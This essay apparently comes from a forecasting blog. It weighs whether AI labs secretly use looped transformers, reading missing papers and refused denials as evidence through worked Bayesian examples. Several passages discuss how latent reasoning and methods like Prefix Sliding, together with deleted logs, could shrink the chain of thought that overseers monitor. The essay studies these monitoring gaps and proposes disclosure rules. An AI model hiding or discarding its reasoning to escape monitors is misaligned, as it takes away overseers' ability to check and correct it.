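Missing papers leave room for guesswork. In April 2026 a developer named Gomez published OpenMythos, a looped transformer presented as a reconstruction of Claude Mythos. TechBriefly (2026) supported the design by citing research in which a looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. That research shows looping can work, but this is true whether or not Anthropic uses it, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of what is inside Mythos. Gomez acknowledged that Mythos might not be looped, saying the code would be useful "whether or not Mythos is actually an RDT" (a recurrent-depth, or looped, transformer).

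The Chinese laboratories are easier to judge by what they release than by any stated policy. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Boss Zhipin all published detailed accounts of how they built their models, and when Z.ai released GLM-5.4, it announced that the model was looped. So if a Chinese company normally releases weights and reports but hasn't mentioned looping, that is fairly good evidence that its released models don't loop. It is much weaker evidence about models the company keeps closed or hasn't finished.

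### OpenAI's record on recurrence

OpenAI has no known paper devoted to recurrent depth from before September 2026. None of the main papers on looped language models between 2018 and August 2026 came from the company. After the leak, commentators such as flyingpenguin and Raschka traced Astra's reported technique to work done elsewhere. OpenAI's own documents about Astra don't cite any earlier work by the company on loops. These sources don't cover every paper, talk or patent by OpenAI's staff, so a minor publication could be missing.

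OpenAI did test the idea publicly once. An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, its 2020 paper on how performance improves with size, compares ordinary transformers with recurrent ones that reuse their layers. The recurrent models did slightly better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary models using the same amount of computation. Schwethelm and colleagues reached much the same conclusion six years later.

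A reader of that appendix would reasonably have expected OpenAI to lose interest, since computation is the main cost of training a frontier model. Outsiders can't rule out that it did, for several years. If The Information's report is right, the company changed its mind at some point before Astra, and nothing it published showed the change.

OpenAI fits the secretive row of the table well. It has never published the depth of GPT-4, it released o1 without a paper on its training, and it kept the first RLSlow results private for more than a year. A forecaster who gave OpenAI a 30% chance of building a looped model should therefore have stayed close to 30% after seeing no papers.

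### Competing explanations for a gap

A laboratory may publish nothing on a technique for several reasons, which would lead to very different forecasts.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible for loops | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No interest | New layers usually make better use of computing power | The company doesn't respond when rivals succeed with loops |
| Failed trials | ByteDance had trouble with stability and reinforcement learning | Negative results, perhaps published later by former staff |
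| A wish to keep reasoning readable | Companies use the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour | A public limit on hidden depth, set before any controversy |
| A working method kept secret | Rivals could copy it | Leaks, later accounts by insiders, or the company's own disclosure |
| Too small a change to write up | Two loops resemble a somewhat deeper model | A line in a technical report or release announcement |

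Papers would be missing under all five explanations, so their absence can't help a forecaster choose between them. The forecaster needs other evidence, and some of the evidence in the last column may arrive years late or not at all.

Before 2025, lack of interest was a sensible default explanation for missing papers. Astral Codex Ten asked Claude Fable to estimate the benefit of extra layers in "generations", such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The model estimated about 0.03 of a generation for doubling the layers by looping and about 0.25 for doubling the real layers. These figures are a language model's guesses rather than measurements, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they varied widely by task. But a company that believed anything close to them would use its computing power for real layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that greater depth means a longer wait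 for each token, which could make large recurrent models less attractive to sell.

Failed trials are the hardest explanation to check, because companies and researchers rarely write up experiments that didn't work. A failure can also be temporary. ByteDance saw no improvement from reinforcement learning on Ouro in 2025, but Boss Zhipin used it on a looped model the following year.

A company that avoids loops for safety reasons has an incentive to say so, since it is giving something up and the decision would reassure customers and regulators. If it never mentions the decision, outsiders can't tell whether it chose to avoid loops or just wasn't interested. A company can also keep its restraint secret. According to The Information, OpenAI had a working method and limited it to keep the chain of thought legible, but hadn't told the public about the method or the limit.

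Companies have a stronger commercial motive for secrecy than they did when o1 came out. Kahn, in the Fortune article on Astra, points out that hiding part of a model's reasoning can make it harder to distill, or use its outputs to train a smaller model. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, including by copying chains of thought. A company would be especially reluctant to describe a technique that both improves a model and protects it from copying.

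Outside tests can narrow the possibilities but rarely leave only one. Astra's no-CoT time horizon jumped, as one would expect if its architecture had secretly changed, but better pretraining could also have caused the jump. Speed and price are no more conclusive, because a looped model and an ordinary model with more layers both take longer per token, and outsiders don't know a company's hardware or profit margin.

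Raschka calls the looping in Astra "just a tiny architectural tweak". If OpenAI's engineers agreed, they may have published no paper mainly because the change seemed too minor, not because they wanted to keep it secret. The looped models released since July 2026 give this explanation some support. Boss Zhipin, Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai disclosed their loops in the material that accompanied a release, so forecasters had no advance notice.

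### Papers that never lead to a product

A paper from an AI lab does not always mean that the lab plans to deploy the technique. Google researchers have published or co-written work on the Universal Transformer, pause tokens, looped language models and *Mixture-of-Recursions*, but none of these techniques is known to be in a Gemini model. Meta published Coconut and ByteDance published Ouro, but neither company is known to have used its method in a commercial model.

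The record so far is almost the reverse of what a simple reading of the papers would suggest.

| | Product with latent reasoning | No such product known |
|---|---|---|
| **Own research papers on building such models** | None | Google, Meta, ByteDance |
| **None known before the product** | OpenAI (reported), Boss Zhipin | Anthropic |

The table doesn't support the idea that companies that publish papers on latent reasoning will be among the first to use it. But six companies are too few to establish a rule, and Google, Meta or ByteDance may still release a looped model. Some of their papers are less than two years old, and trained chain of thought took 31 months to reach a product.

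One reason may be selection. If managers hold back the work that would help competitors, the papers they approve are more likely to describe methods with little commercial value. Suppose a laboratory publishes on a technique 5% of the time when it is building a product with it and 15% of the time when it isn't. Starting from 30%, a paper then lowers the chance that it is building to

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 12.5%,

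and silence raises it slightly, to 32%. In the first table, a paper from an open laboratory raised the same estimate to 75%. The direction of the evidence depends on why the laboratory publishes, which outsiders usually have to guess.

DeepMind's reported publication rules make it likely that it holds back some valuable methods, but probably not all of them. Many papers come from interns and university partners who need publications for their careers, and managers can't always tell early which methods will be valuable. A paper can also correctly indicate what a lab is working on but not the method it ends up using, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* may have done for o1.

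The content of a paper can help a forecaster judge which case applies. A small experiment on artificial puzzles costs little and doesn't commit the company to anything. Training Ouro was a much larger investment, and ByteDance's paper dealt with practical problems such as memory use. I give Ouro considerably more weight than Coconut as a sign of commercial interest, even though neither has led to a known product.

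### What rivals have said since Astra

Astra gave other companies an obvious occasion to say whether their models use recurrence. Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai did so in November by announcing looped models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made no known public statement about whether their models use recurrence.

Individual employees have commented on the technique in general. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a gradual slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be a major tragedy. These are one researcher's views and don't show what Gemini contains.

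Microsoft Research published *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen, 2026) 15 days after Astra's release. Two weeks is a short time to run and write up new experiments, so the work probably began before the leak. The paper is a sign of Microsoft's interest in latent reasoning, but as with the papers from Google and Meta, it is uncertain whether the company uses the technique in its products.

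OpenAI's position has also become less clear. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the company disputes The Information's report that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and may have made its thoughts less transparent. Mills doesn't say which part OpenAI disputes. It may reject only the claim about transparency, which would fit its researchers' statements that architecture didn't cause the drop in monitorability. OpenAI also told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintended.

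### Asking directly

A company's refusal to say whether it uses loops is better evidence that it does than the absence of a paper. Companies have many reasons not to write papers, but one that doesn't use loops can say so in a sentence with little downside.

Suppose that reporters ask a company whether its model loops its layers. In another invented example, 60% of companies that don't use loops would deny it, while 5% of those that do would also deny it, perhaps by relying on a narrow definition. Starting from 30%, a denial lowers the chance that the model is looped to about 3%. Without a denial, the chance rises to

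0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40) ≈ 50%.

By comparison, the lack of a paper from a secretive laboratory lowered the same estimate from 30% to 28%, so OpenAI's failure to give a plain denial during the uproar was more informative than its years without a paper. Anthropic and Google haven't faced similar public pressure to answer, so their silence is still mostly weak evidence.

Companies can remove this information by always refusing to discuss architecture. If every company refuses regardless of what it is building, a refusal leaves the estimate at 30%. Joshua Achiam's reply that he would neither confirm nor deny the reporting about Astra would have this effect if everyone at OpenAI consistently did the same. His colleagues instead issued partial denials, which are why outsiders know as much as they do.

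### Proposals for disclosure

A rule requiring developers to disclose latent reasoning could make these estimates unnecessary. The 2025 joint statement on monitorability asked developers to explain such architectures in their system cards, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI's card for Astra contains no such explanation.

OpenAI's staff have since called for stronger measures. Jasmine Wang proposed that several laboratories make a commitment or adopt a standard to avoid neuralese, and Micah Carroll wanted companies to agree on limits for monitorability. Pachocki argued in *An Alien Mind* for widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. According to Mills, Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards". As of early December 2026, no such standard is publicly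 known to be in force.

The wording of a standard would determine how much outsiders could learn from it. Some safety researchers favour banning any design in which a model feeds its own vectors back into itself without first converting them to words. A company could say yes or no to whether its model uses such a design, but the ban would apply equally to Nanbeige4.2, with its two loops, and to a model with thousands. Others prefer a limit on hidden serial depth, which is closer to what overseers care about. A company could meet that limit without revealing whether its model loops, so forecasters would learn only how deep the model is.

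A useful disclosure would therefore cover at least four points:

- how many times the model runs each layer for customers;
- the largest number of loops it ran in training;
- whether late results from one token can reach the early layers of the next without becoming text;
- its hidden serial depth, with the method of counting.

The second point would address Greenblatt's concern that OpenAI could make Astra run more loops after release. The third would show whether a limit on each token also limits the whole response.

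Even this list would miss some changes that matter for monitoring. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, a method that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of the text between them. It doesn't have to add loops or hidden depth. If the developer also deleted the discarded text from its logs, an overseer would have less to read afterwards.

Public disclosure would also help competitors, as Achiam objected. An audit of the kind Ball proposed would hide most of the design, but if the auditor published whether the model used recurrence, rivals could still learn that a leading laboratory considers loops worth using. If the auditor published only whether the model stayed below an agreed depth, the company would keep its use of recurrence secret, and forecasters would still have to infer everything else about the design.
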